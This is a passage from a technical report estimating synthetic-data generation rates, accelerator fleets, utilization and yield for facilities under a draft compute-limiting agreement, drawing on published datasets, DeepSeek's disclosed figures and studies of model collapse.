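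### Rates for actual datasets

Benchmarks measure tuned systems over short periods. The figures Niklaus and colleagues collected for four synthetic datasets made on H100s offer a check on benchmark results. They give the size of each dataset and the GPU-hours it took (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The last column converts their hourly rates to rates per second.

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens (billions) | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour | Tokens per second |
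|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 | over 10,000 | under 2.5 million | under 700 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 | about 352,000 | about 1.1 million | about 320 |
| SYNTH | fine-tuned models | 80 | 4,000 | 20 million | about 5,600 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 | about 14,700 | about 33.1 million | about 9,200 |

REWIRE and FinePhrase are similarly sized datasets of rephrased web text, but REWIRE took 24 times as many GPU-hours to generate. Most of the difference comes from the generator, since REWIRE used Llama 3.3, which has 41 times as many parameters as FinePhrase's SmolLM2. REWIRE's method may also contribute, because it prompts the model to reason about a document and plan the new version before writing it, which produces extra tokens that need not be kept in the dataset.

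The FinePhrase figure needs correcting because Hugging Face, which built the dataset, calculated the GPU-hours from a benchmark rate of about 9,200 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, 100 H100s would have finished in about six days, but the run took about two weeks because of restarts, failed workers and competition for the cluster. If all 100 GPUs were available for the full 14 days, they averaged about 4,000 tokens per second each. In the time formula, this loss belongs in utilization, u, and reducing r as well would count it twice.

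SmolLM2's speed came partly from speculative decoding, which works less well for larger generators. In this technique, the software guesses several tokens ahead, for instance by copying phrases that have already appeared, and the model checks all the guesses in one step. Rephrased text repeats many phrases from its source, so the guesses are often right. Hugging Face found that SmolLM2 1.7B ran 1.75 times as fast with this and other settings. One form of the technique slowed gpt-oss-120B by 16%, because the model accepted only 20% to 31% of the guesses.

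FinePhrase's rate would therefore greatly underestimate the GPU time needed for a corpus written by a much stronger model. At 9,200 tokens per second, REWIRE's 400 billion tokens would have taken about 12,000 GPU-hours instead of 352,000. In their own experiments with smaller models, Niklaus and colleagues found that moving to generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters increased GPU time by 5 to 10 times.

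### How much of a chip's peak reaches the output

Peak arithmetic gives another misleading shortcut. For an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, it would put r at 62,000. Hugging Face's measured rate of 6,443 tokens per second for Qwen3-8B corresponds to

6,443 × 16 billion = 103 trillion FLOP per second

or about 10% of the chip's peak of 990 trillion. The next table makes the same calculation for several generators. Hugging Face had them all rewrite web documents as tutorials on H100s, and tuned the software for each one.

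| Generator | Active parameters (billions) | Output tokens per second per H100 | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.135 | 45,540 | 1.2% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 | 9,200 | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 8,086 | 6.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 | 6,117 | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 6,443 | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 1,724 | 9.4% |

The last column is not constant because throughput does not fall in proportion to active parameters among the smallest models. The 8-billion-parameter model has 59 times as many parameters as the smallest one but is only seven times slower. Very small models spend more of their time on the cache and on fixed overheads, which do not shrink in proportion to their parameters. Above about 8 billion parameters, throughput is closer to inversely proportional to parameter count, at least for dense models. Gemma has 3.4 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and is 3.7 times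 slower. REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter generator reached about 4.5% of the peak in production.

Active parameters alone do not predict the throughput of mixture-of-experts models, because their other parameters also take up memory. gpt-oss-120B is slightly slower than the dense Qwen3-8B even though it uses fewer parameters per token. For DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA reported offline throughput of 1,253 tokens per second per GPU on its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but MLCommons did not verify the result. This is about 9% of an H100's peak, similar to the larger dense models in the table.

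These shares count only the tokens the models wrote, so they understate how much computation the chips did. FinePhrase's generator read a 350-billion-token sample of web text four times, once for each format, and wrote 486 billion tokens, so it read nearly three tokens for each one it wrote. Including the tokens read would raise SmolLM2's share from about 3% to 12%, if the benchmark rate held for the whole job. The lower share is the useful one for estimating r, since the time formula counts only output.

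The share also depends on which peak the analyst uses. DeepSeek-R1's rate on a GB300 amounts to about 690 trillion FLOP per second, which is 28% of the chip's 16-bit peak of about 2,500 trillion. The chip's 4-bit peak is roughly six times higher. Ten percent of the 16-bit peak is a reasonable first guess for a mid-sized generator on an H100, but it would be too low for newer chips that calculate with 4-bit numbers.

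### Low, middle and high values

The calculations in later sections use three values of r, all for generators that someone might choose for a large corpus today. None of the values accounts for time lost to repairs or other users.

| Value | Output tokens per second per accelerator | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | A large dense model, such as a 70-billion-parameter generator on H100s or Llama 3.1 405B on GB300s |
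| Middle | 5,000 | gpt-oss-120B on H100s, or DeepSeek-R1 on GB300s with longer prompts than in MLPerf |
| High | 15,000 | gpt-oss-120B on GB300s, or DeepSeek-R1 on Vera Rubin chips, at close to benchmark speed |

The middle value is a little below Hugging Face's measurement for gpt-oss-120B and just over half the MLPerf rate for DeepSeek-R1 on a GB300. It suits a facility with an efficient open model and competent engineers. The low value mainly reflects the choice of generator. An operator who wanted more text could switch to a mixture-of-experts model on the same chips and generate many times as much, so the low value is a poor basis for assuming a facility is harmless. A generator with 1 or 2 billion parameters would exceed the middle value even on H100s.

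DeepSeek-R1 on H100-class chips falls between the low and middle values, at about 1,250 tokens per second. An analyst who knows both the generator and the chip should use a measured rate for that pair and adjust it for prompt length.

The three values are rates per physical chip, but the draft agreement defines facility size in H100-equivalents. Based on peak 16-bit performance, one GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents would contain about 4,000 GB300s. The high value of 15,000 tokens per second per GB300 is therefore about 6,000 per H100-equivalent. Multiplying 15,000 by 10,000 would overstate the facility's output by a factor of 2.5.

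## Counting accelerators and the hours they can give

The formula's two remaining supply terms are N, the number of accelerators, and u, the share of their achievable throughput that goes to the corpus. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would read N from a register, but everyone else depends on outside estimates. The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, which infers stocks of chips from sales, company accounts and analysts' research. It infers the size of individual sites mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements.

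### Chips by owner

Epoch AI puts total sales of leading AI chips through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about a quarter of that computing capacity, mostly in its own TPUs. An article on longform.social gives Epoch's figures for the next four companies.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of total |
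|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| All Chinese customers | about 1 | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 5 | 25% |

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The last row is the remainder. Epoch AI found that the five American companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so a few firms would own most of the capacity in permitted facilities.

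Those firms would not necessarily decide what the chips are used to generate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch's ownership data count rented chips under their owner, not the renter. The data also slightly overcount the chips in operation, because vendors record a sale when hardware reaches its first buyer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so a year-old count may be far too low.

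### The largest sites

Estimating how fast a single facility could generate the corpus requires knowing its capacity. These are the five largest sites that Epoch AI listed in late November 2026, with a large Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) for comparison. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware, excluding cooling.

| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
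|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |

In September 2024 the largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months on average. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It also expects its figures for record-setting sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time, and those for other sites within a factor of 1.5. Forecasts are less certain. In June, Epoch projected that Prometheus would reach a million H100-equivalents by October, but the November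 list still has it at 770,000.

A megawatt supports about two and a half times as much computing capacity at Abilene as at Horinger (last column), because the chips differ in efficiency. An inspector who checks a declared chip count against electricity readings can therefore detect a site that is far larger than declared, but can't confirm N to within a few percent without also knowing which chips are inside.

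### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's. The definition used so far compares 16-bit rates. Most recent chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, as the H100 does, so the two definitions usually agree. But neither includes memory, which often sets the speed of decode.

NVIDIA's H200 is a clear case. It has the same peak arithmetic as the H100 and so counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has 141 billion bytes of memory instead of 80 billion and reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second instead of 3.35 trillion. The earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, with 1,500 tokens of cache per request, gave a memory limit of about 12,000 tokens per second on an H100. An H200 has room for about 555 such requests instead of 284, and it can read its whole memory about 34 times per second. Its limit is

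555 × 34 ≈ 19,000 tokens per second

or nearly 60% more from a chip that counts the same.

The gap can be much wider when a large model has to answer quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200*, an H200 running DeepSeek-R1 delivers 152 tokens per second at 98 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100* lists the H100 at $15.70 per million tokens and $1.30 per chip-hour at nearly the same speed per user, which works out to only 23 tokens per second. One likely reason is that DeepSeek-R1's weights, about 671 billion bytes at 8 bits each, don't fit in the 640 billion bytes of memory in a server of eight H100s but fit easily in a server of eight H200s. Bulk generation doesn't need such speeds, so the 60% difference is a better guide than this sixfold one.

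Counting in H100-equivalents can also understate how much text a fleet could generate. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for sale in China under US export controls, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic capacity but slightly more memory, which it reads about a fifth faster. In the same 8-billion-parameter example, arithmetic limits an H20 to about 9,000 tokens per second, three-quarters of the H100's maximum. A facility with 10,000 H20s would count as 1,500 H100-equivalents but might generate as much text as several thousand H100s. MIRI later added a memory limit to the definition of a covered cluster, which deals with this problem for small groups of chips. Under the arithmetic limit alone, an owner could keep about 107 H20s outside declared facilities, but the memory limit reduces that to 13.

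Some newer models depend less on memory. DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention, which compresses the KV cache so that a chip does far more arithmetic for each byte it reads. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) estimates that it does over a hundred times more than with the standard design, enough to move attention during decode towards being limited by computation. The paper argues that mixture-of-experts layers can move the same way if an operator spreads the experts over a pool of chips and batches enough requests. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) says that a mixture-of-experts model needs many more simultaneous users than a dense one to become economical. This matters less for bulk generation than for a small chat service, because a corpus maker can supply as many requests as it needs.

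H100-equivalents are a tolerable guide to output when a large facility runs models like DeepSeek's, but a poor guide for dense models with ordinary attention. An analyst who has the register should instead use the number of chips of each type it lists and a rate measured on that type.

### Four fleets

The later calculations use fleets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 accelerators. These numbers count physical chips, to match the three values of r, so a fleet's size in H100-equivalents depends on which chip it uses.

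| Accelerators | H100-equivalents if all are H100s | H100-equivalents if all are GB300s | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | With H100s, the size below which the draft moves clusters to shared sites |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | With H100s, the size above which the draft lets a data centre stay in place |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | Colossus 1 in September 2024, or Abilene at the end of 2025 |
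| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 | Abilene in November 2026; no site yet reaches the GB300 figure |

Colossus 2 would have about 590,000 accelerators if it held only GB300s. The largest fleet, of a million accelerators, is therefore slightly beyond present single sites if it uses modern chips. Epoch AI projects sites of 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more from late 2027. The accelerators also need not be in one place, because an owner could divide a corpus among several facilities. Google's chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 2 million GB300s, and all the chips in China to about 400,000. If an agreement limits what each facility may do, the owner's total across facilities may therefore matter more than the largest site.

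### Utilization

A facility that serves the public has to be large enough for its busiest hour. Demand falls at night, and requests arrive in bursts even within an hour, so an operator keeps some capacity free to avoid delays. It also needs spare servers in case others fail, and it takes servers offline for maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres draw on average 60 to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. This only approximates how busy the chips are, because an idle chip still uses some electricity and a working one may use less than its rated maximum.

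A facility devoted to generation avoids most of this loss. Its queue of prompts never runs out, so it stays busy at night and needs no spare capacity for peaks. It also needs few standby servers, since a failure loses only the documents in progress, which another server can regenerate. Repairs, restarts and uneven loads still cause some loss. The top of Epoch's range suggests a u of about 0.8 for a well-run facility of this kind, and the later calculations use that value. Actual projects can do much worse, as with Hugging Face's FinePhrase run, which had to compete for its cluster and achieved about 0.43 of the benchmark rate.

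An operator could instead leave its ordinary service alone and generate only in idle hours. Then u is the unused share of capacity, minus the share lost to maintenance. Epoch's power figures leave a gap of 20 to 40%, not all of it usable, and the DeepSeek data below give 18%, so 0.2 is a reasonable value. With 100,000 accelerators, idle hours would then provide as much work as 20,000 accelerators running all the time. The operator would usually generate with a model the facility already serves, so it would not have to load another. But this work would raise power use at night, and an inspector with hourly readings could check whether the daily curve had become unusually flat.

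Facilities devoted to generation would therefore produce a corpus about four times as fast as facilities using only their idle hours. That difference is small compared with the factor of 1,000 between the smallest and largest fleets or the factor of 50 between the low and high values of r. An agreement that kept permitted facilities busy with real customers would slow the generation of a corpus but would not prevent it.

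### A day of DeepSeek's service

Operators rarely disclose both how many chips they use and how many tokens they produce. DeepSeek disclosed both for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. The figures cover all requests to its V3 and R1 models through its website, app and API. The service ran on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

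| Quantity | Disclosed value |
|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers in use, on average | 226.75 |
| Eight-GPU servers in use, at peak | 278 |
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Input tokens found in cache | 342 billion (56.3%) |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Output speed for each user | 20 to 22 tokens per second |
| Average input rate of a prefill server, cached tokens included | about 73,700 tokens per second |
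| Average output rate of a decode server | about 14,800 tokens per second |

Output per GPU follows from the daily total:

168 billion / (226.75 × 8 × 86,400) ≈ 1,070 tokens per second

This figure counts every GPU in use, whether it was processing prompts or generating replies. DeepSeek runs the two phases on separate servers, and each server that generates replies (a decode server) produces 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per GPU. Multiplying 1,850 by the number of GPUs in the whole fleet would overstate the fleet's output by 73%.

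The disclosed server rates are averages over the whole day, as the token totals confirm. Writing 168 billion tokens at 14,800 per second per server takes about 131 servers a full day, and reading 608 billion at 73,700 takes about 95. The total is 227, almost exactly the average number in use. The rates therefore already include slack periods on those servers and the effect of keeping replies at a readable speed.

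The makers of SGLang, a free program for running language models, tested how much faster the same kind of hardware can go. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-GPU server on 96 H100s, with inputs of 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek's live rate was two-thirds of that. The live service also handled longer texts, with an average of 4,989 tokens in cache behind each token it wrote, so idle time doesn't explain the whole difference.

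Prompt length and caching also affect the rate. DeepSeek's system received 3.6 input tokens for every token it generated, but more than half of that input was text it had already processed and stored, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. A facility that rephrased millions of different web pages could reuse little stored text. If DeepSeek had needed to process all 608 billion input tokens afresh, its prefill servers would have had 2.3 times as much work and output per GPU would have dropped to about 700 tokens per second, assuming the stored tokens had required no computation. Short prompts would raise the rate towards 1,850.

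At night DeepSeek moved servers from its public service to research and training. The public service used an average of 82% of its peak number of servers, which left about 51 servers, or 410 GPUs, free for other work. A permitted inference facility could not use these GPUs for training above the agreed limits, but at 1,070 tokens per second each, they could generate about 38 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek also lowers its prices at night, which encourages customers to run work that can wait during the same hours.

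### Discounting idle time once

The DeepSeek figures show how easily an estimate can subtract the same idle time twice. Suppose an analyst knows that the service had 278 servers, or 2,224 GPUs, and wants to reproduce its daily output. Two correct methods are available:

- Use 1,070 tokens per second, the rate for GPUs in use, and set u to 0.82 for the hours when the service gave servers up.
- Divide the day's output by all 2,224 GPUs, which gives about 874 tokens per second, and set u to 1.

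Both give 168 billion tokens. Applying a u of 0.82 to the 874 would give only 137 billion, which is too low because the 874 already accounts for the servers' absence. The same double counting can happen with any rate from a finished project, such as one based on the GPU-hours that went into a published dataset. A rate from a short benchmark run needs a discount for utilization, but a rate achieved over a whole run needs one only if the new facility would be less busy than the old one.

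### Google's token totals

No comparable disclosure exists for a larger service, but Google publishes its total traffic. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that. The latest total is about 1.2 billion tokens per second.

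Developers using Google's models in their own software, through its APIs, accounted for 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of the total. They had used 10 billion a minute at the end of 2025 and more than 16 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). By late October they were using nearly 32 billion a minute, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Google's internal developer tools used another 3 trillion tokens a day in May, six times as many as in March.

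These are counts of the tokens that Google's models read, write and generate in hidden reasoning. The total can rise without anyone asking more questions, although Pichai offers it as a proxy for how widely people use AI. A chatbot rereads the earlier conversation at every turn, a coding agent may read the same files dozens of times, and a reasoning model may write pages of notes before a one-line answer. Images and video also become tokens. Pichai gives no breakdown and does not mention whether the total includes cached input.

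The output share therefore has to be estimated from other data. Output made up 22% of all tokens in DeepSeek's service and 11% in the chat workload behind SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI355X*. Google's share could be lower than either, since AI answers in its search engine draw on long web pages and agents reprocess their own histories. Heavy use of hidden reasoning would raise it. A range of 5 to 25% seems fair, with 10% as a central guess. At 10%, Google's models would generate about 120 million tokens per second, or 10 trillion a day, with a plausible range of 5 to 26 trillion a day. Much of this may be reasoning that no user sees, and customers own or control much of the rest.

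Comparing Google with DeepSeek on input and output tokens combined avoids the guess about output. DeepSeek handled about 4,950 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, Google's 1.2 billion tokens per second would need about 240,000 H800s, or only 5% of the computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. The share is probably this low for several reasons. Google also uses its chips for research, training, advertising and content recommendations, and rents many to cloud customers who run other models. Its own models may need more computation per token than DeepSeek's, and fast replies reduce throughput.

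Google's chips could therefore generate more tokens than its services now produce. With the middle value of r and a u of 0.8, 100,000 accelerators would generate 400 million tokens per second, more than three times the central estimate for all Google's services. That rate assumes an efficient open model and work that can wait, and nobody has reported running a single generation job on that many chips. The calculation for 1,000 accelerators has firmer support, because DeepSeek ran about 1,800 GPUs for a full day and published the number of tokens they generated.

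## Discounting raw output for quality and repetition

The last term in the time formula is yield, y, the share of generated tokens worth keeping. Completed projects imply values from below 0.1 to nearly 1. Rewritten web pages can be useful for pretraining even if they contain mistakes, so a project may keep almost all of them. Worked solutions and agent transcripts are valuable mainly when they are correct, and a generator may fail several times for each success. Those failures lower y because generating them still takes time.

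### From source text to finished corpus

Makers of web corpora do most of their filtering before a generator writes anything. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al.) describes a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text and rates 1.3 trillion of them, or 9%, as highly educational. Filters often remove up to 99% of a raw web crawl, according to *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2025). This filtering doesn't lower y, because no accelerator spent time generating the rejected pages.

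Selection limits how much source text there is to rephrase. FinePhrase has about 1.4 synthetic tokens per source token, so at that ratio a 15-trillion-token synthetic corpus needs nearly 11 trillion tokens of source text. At the higher ratio in Nemotron-CC, it needs about 4.5 trillion.

Rephrasing also works on pages that the filters reject, which loosens this limit. Niklaus and colleagues trained one model only on high-quality web pages and another on an equal mix of those pages and rewritten low-quality pages. The model trained on the mix averaged 12.99 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 11.82 for the model trained only on high-quality pages. In REWIRE, Nguyen and colleagues' rewriting project, about 82% of the selected rewrites came from documents that a standard filter would have discarded.

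How much of the output is meant to be kept depends on the prompt. For REWIRE, Nguyen and colleagues deleted the thinking that came before each rewrite, then kept the 10% of rewrites that a quality classifier scored highest. They released 44.4 billion of about 400 billion generated tokens, according to the *Dataset Card for Recycling-The-Web Synthetic Data*, so y was about 0.11. That is so close to the filter's 10% that the 400 billion probably excludes the deleted thinking. If it does, and the thinking was as long as the rewrites, counting the thinking lowers y to about 0.055.

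REWIRE's generator produced about 320 tokens per second per H100, but at a yield of 0.11 only about 35 of them were usable. A rate taken from a finished dataset already includes y if the tokens were counted after filtering, so analysts should check which count was used.

At the other extreme, the published FinePhrase dataset contains all 486 billion tokens that its generator wrote, so its yield is close to 1. Much of that text is flawed. When Niklaus and colleagues checked 1,000 of the generator's maths problems, only 68% had complete solutions. In a larger sample, 23% of the outputs contained no digits and 57% of the equations were right. A strict filter would have removed at least a third of this material, yet models trained on it did better than those trained on tidier text from other generators.

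Between these extremes, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes a more ordinary clean-up of synthetic post-training data, which removed introductory remarks such as a chatbot's opening pleasantries and then filtered the examples to match the lengths of human-written ones. Average length fell from 227 to 180 tokens for helpful answers and from 488 to 402 for summaries. The token yield of this step would be about 0.8 if no examples were lost, and lower otherwise.

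The best cut-off depends partly on the training budget. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering web text matters less as training computation grows, but predicts that it will remain important where computation is the bottleneck. A cap of 10^24 FLOP deliberately makes computation the bottleneck, so a developer under the cap would have reason to filter harder than one without it, and to accept a lower y.

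### Repetition

Pipelines usually also remove near-duplicates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares documents by meaning, while the method in *Human or Synthetic?* looks for shared sequences of five tokens. Few sources report retention rates for this step, so an analyst has to assume one. Rephrasing the same page in four formats produces four documents that a text-matching filter would keep, though they repeat the same facts.

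Such a filter can also miss subtler repetition. Niklaus and colleagues describe "template collapse", in which a generator writes almost every document to the same pattern. They asked several models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to turn web pages into maths problems and collected 10,000 outputs from each. Alibaba's Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its outputs with the same ten characters and used only 40 different openings. SmolLM2, the FinePhrase generator, used 1,897. Qwen 3 followed the instructions more faithfully and got 79% of its equations right, but its text led to a lower average score across four formats, 14.49 against 16.55 for SmolLM2's.

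The low diversity is a plausible cause, but rigid formatting had only a fairly weak negative correlation with later performance across the models (−0.29). Another plausible cause is that SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting tasks. Whatever the cause, Qwen 3's documents would have passed most filters, so an analyst could assign both generators the same y and r and calculate the same time for two corpora of different value.

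### What the training experiments found

Researchers test the value of synthetic text by training many small models on different mixtures. In the largest such study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and to write new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. They scored each trained model by its loss on human-written text. Loss falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token.

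Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times sooner than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook chapters was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text was around 30% in a finer search over proportions.

To project these results to larger corpora, Kang and colleagues fitted a curve for models with 1 billion parameters:

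loss = b / T^β + E

Here T is the number of training tokens, b and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The curve, fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the loss at 200 billion to within 0.41%. The paper extends the curve to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times its longest run, so the size of the benefit at full pretraining scale is a projection. The web text used for comparison was also unfiltered, which makes a large speed-up easier to achieve.

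Niklaus and colleagues measured benchmark scores instead of loss, and their results favour synthetic text more. Each of their main experiments trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. The best score with web text alone was 13.8. Adding 10% synthetic text raised it to 15.1, and the score levelled off at 16.7 to 16.8 for shares between 60% and 90%. Shares of 60 to 80% were nominally best, but their lead over 90% was smaller than the random variation between runs. In a separate check on models from 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters, an equal mixture of web and synthetic text scored about 5 points higher than web text alone at every size.

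The choice of test probably explains part of the gap between 30% and 60–80%. Training on human prose helps a model achieve a lower loss on human prose, while many benchmarks consist of questions and answers, which are plentiful in FinePhrase. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking data that resembles the test for better data. Models trained on their synthetic formats scored far higher than those trained on web text on reading comprehension, but lower on two tests of everyday common sense. For the estimate, the best synthetic share, s, is uncertain by more than a factor of two, and the 45% in K2-Horizon lies within the range.

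Entirely synthetic training is possible but usually worse. With a different generator, Niklaus and colleagues compared it with an equal mix of synthetic and web text:

| Format | Synthetic only | Half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

REWIRE shows the same pattern. With 3-billion-parameter models, rewritten text alone averaged 0.317 across 22 tasks, compared with 0.362 for filtered web text and 0.375 for the best mixture. With 7-billion-parameter models, an equal mixture beat web text by 2.5 percentage points and also beat web text from a pool twice the size. *RePro* (2025) is a partial exception because its recycled text alone outperformed filtered web text, but the combination was still best.

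DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* reports the most striking speed-ups, using a rephrasing method it introduces called BeyondWeb. An 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data to match the performance of the same model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. This is a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up over the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI started from carefully selected pages, so rephrasing may not account for the whole gain over RedPajama.

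Even so, the result shows an effect that y does not measure. If one token is as useful for training as several others, a developer needs a smaller corpus, which lowers D but leaves y unchanged. Additional tokens can also become less useful as a corpus grows. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* found that gains from synthetic maths data began to fade near 300 billion tokens. A facility could generate the next trillion at the same speed and yield, but the developer would get much less from them.

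The realistic alternative to synthetic text is often to repeat human text. In one experiment in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a small model given only 0.4 billion human-written tokens stopped improving after about 14 passes (5.5 billion tokens), with an average score of 0.436. The same model scored 0.484 when it had enough unique text. Poor synthetic data does not close this gap. DatologyAI found that having a model simply continue existing web pages was little better than repeating them.

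### How large the generator has to be

Nguyen and colleagues chose a 70-billion-parameter generator for REWIRE because their method draws on the model's knowledge and reasoning as well as its ability to reword, but they did not test smaller ones. Niklaus and colleagues tested five sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The columns give the generator's size, and "student" means the model trained on its text.

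| Prompt and student | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, 1.2B student | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| Maths problems, 6.2B student | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |
| REWIRE's prompt, 1.2B student | 13.29 | 13.73 | 14.58 | 14.33 | 14.24 |

Generators above 1 billion parameters bring no consistent gain for maths problems. REWIRE's more complicated prompt needs a bigger generator, but 4 billion parameters is enough. In other studies, DatologyAI saw little improvement above 3 billion parameters, while Kang and colleagues found that 8 billion beat 3 billion. In the latter study, 70 billion was no better than 8 billion for questions and answers, and worse for clear prose.

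None of these experiments supports the claim that rephrasing needs a 70-billion-parameter generator. But they all used students of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a much larger student might benefit from differences that a small one cannot pick up. The draft cap would limit a student trained on 15 trillion tokens to 11 billion active parameters, which is reasonably close to the sizes tested. A facility producing data for such a student could use a small, fast generator, so the low value of r would be far too pessimistic for rephrasing.

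### Model collapse

A common objection is that models trained on other models' output deteriorate. Each model learns from a finite sample of text, which may lack some rare words, facts and styles. The next model learns from the first one's output and misses more of them, and over successive generations the text becomes narrow and eventually useless. Shumailov and colleagues named this model collapse and described it in *Nature* in 2024. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that it is inevitable when each generation trains only on synthetic data.

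*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple case, data that follow a bell curve in many dimensions. If synthetic samples completely replace the real ones in every generation, the expected distance from the original distribution is at least

1 − exp(−g² × d / (128 × π × n))

where g is the number of generations, d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest sample in any generation. A distance of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and 1 that they do not overlap. Because g is squared, a larger sample only postpones the collapse. But with a million dimensions and a billion samples, the bound is 0.0000025 after one generation and reaches 0.63 only after about 630. As a lower bound for an idealized case, it does not guarantee that one round is harmless, but it gives no reason to expect collapse from one round either.

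The usual reply is that developers add synthetic text to human text instead of replacing it. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that keeping the original data in every round prevents the runaway loss, and *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. Hugging Face calls inevitable collapse a misconception because the 2024 experiments trained models repeatedly and exclusively on their own output, which practitioners do not do.

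*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. Kang and colleagues object that such proofs concern simplified models and that the accompanying language experiments were small. In their own experiments, a mixture containing one-third rephrased text had a lower projected minimum loss (E) than web text alone, which contradicts the prediction. Textbook-style synthetic text, which has no source document to keep it varied, behaved much as the theory predicts.

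A permitted facility would also face milder conditions than those in the theory. Its generator is an existing model that learned mostly from human text, and the new model would be the first generation after it. Under the draft cap, the new model would usually be weaker than the generator, so a developer would have little reason to use it to write a second corpus. The human text would still be available. Collapse is therefore a good argument against an entirely synthetic corpus written from scratch, but a weak one against trillions of rephrased tokens mixed with web pages.

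### Solutions and transcripts checked for correctness

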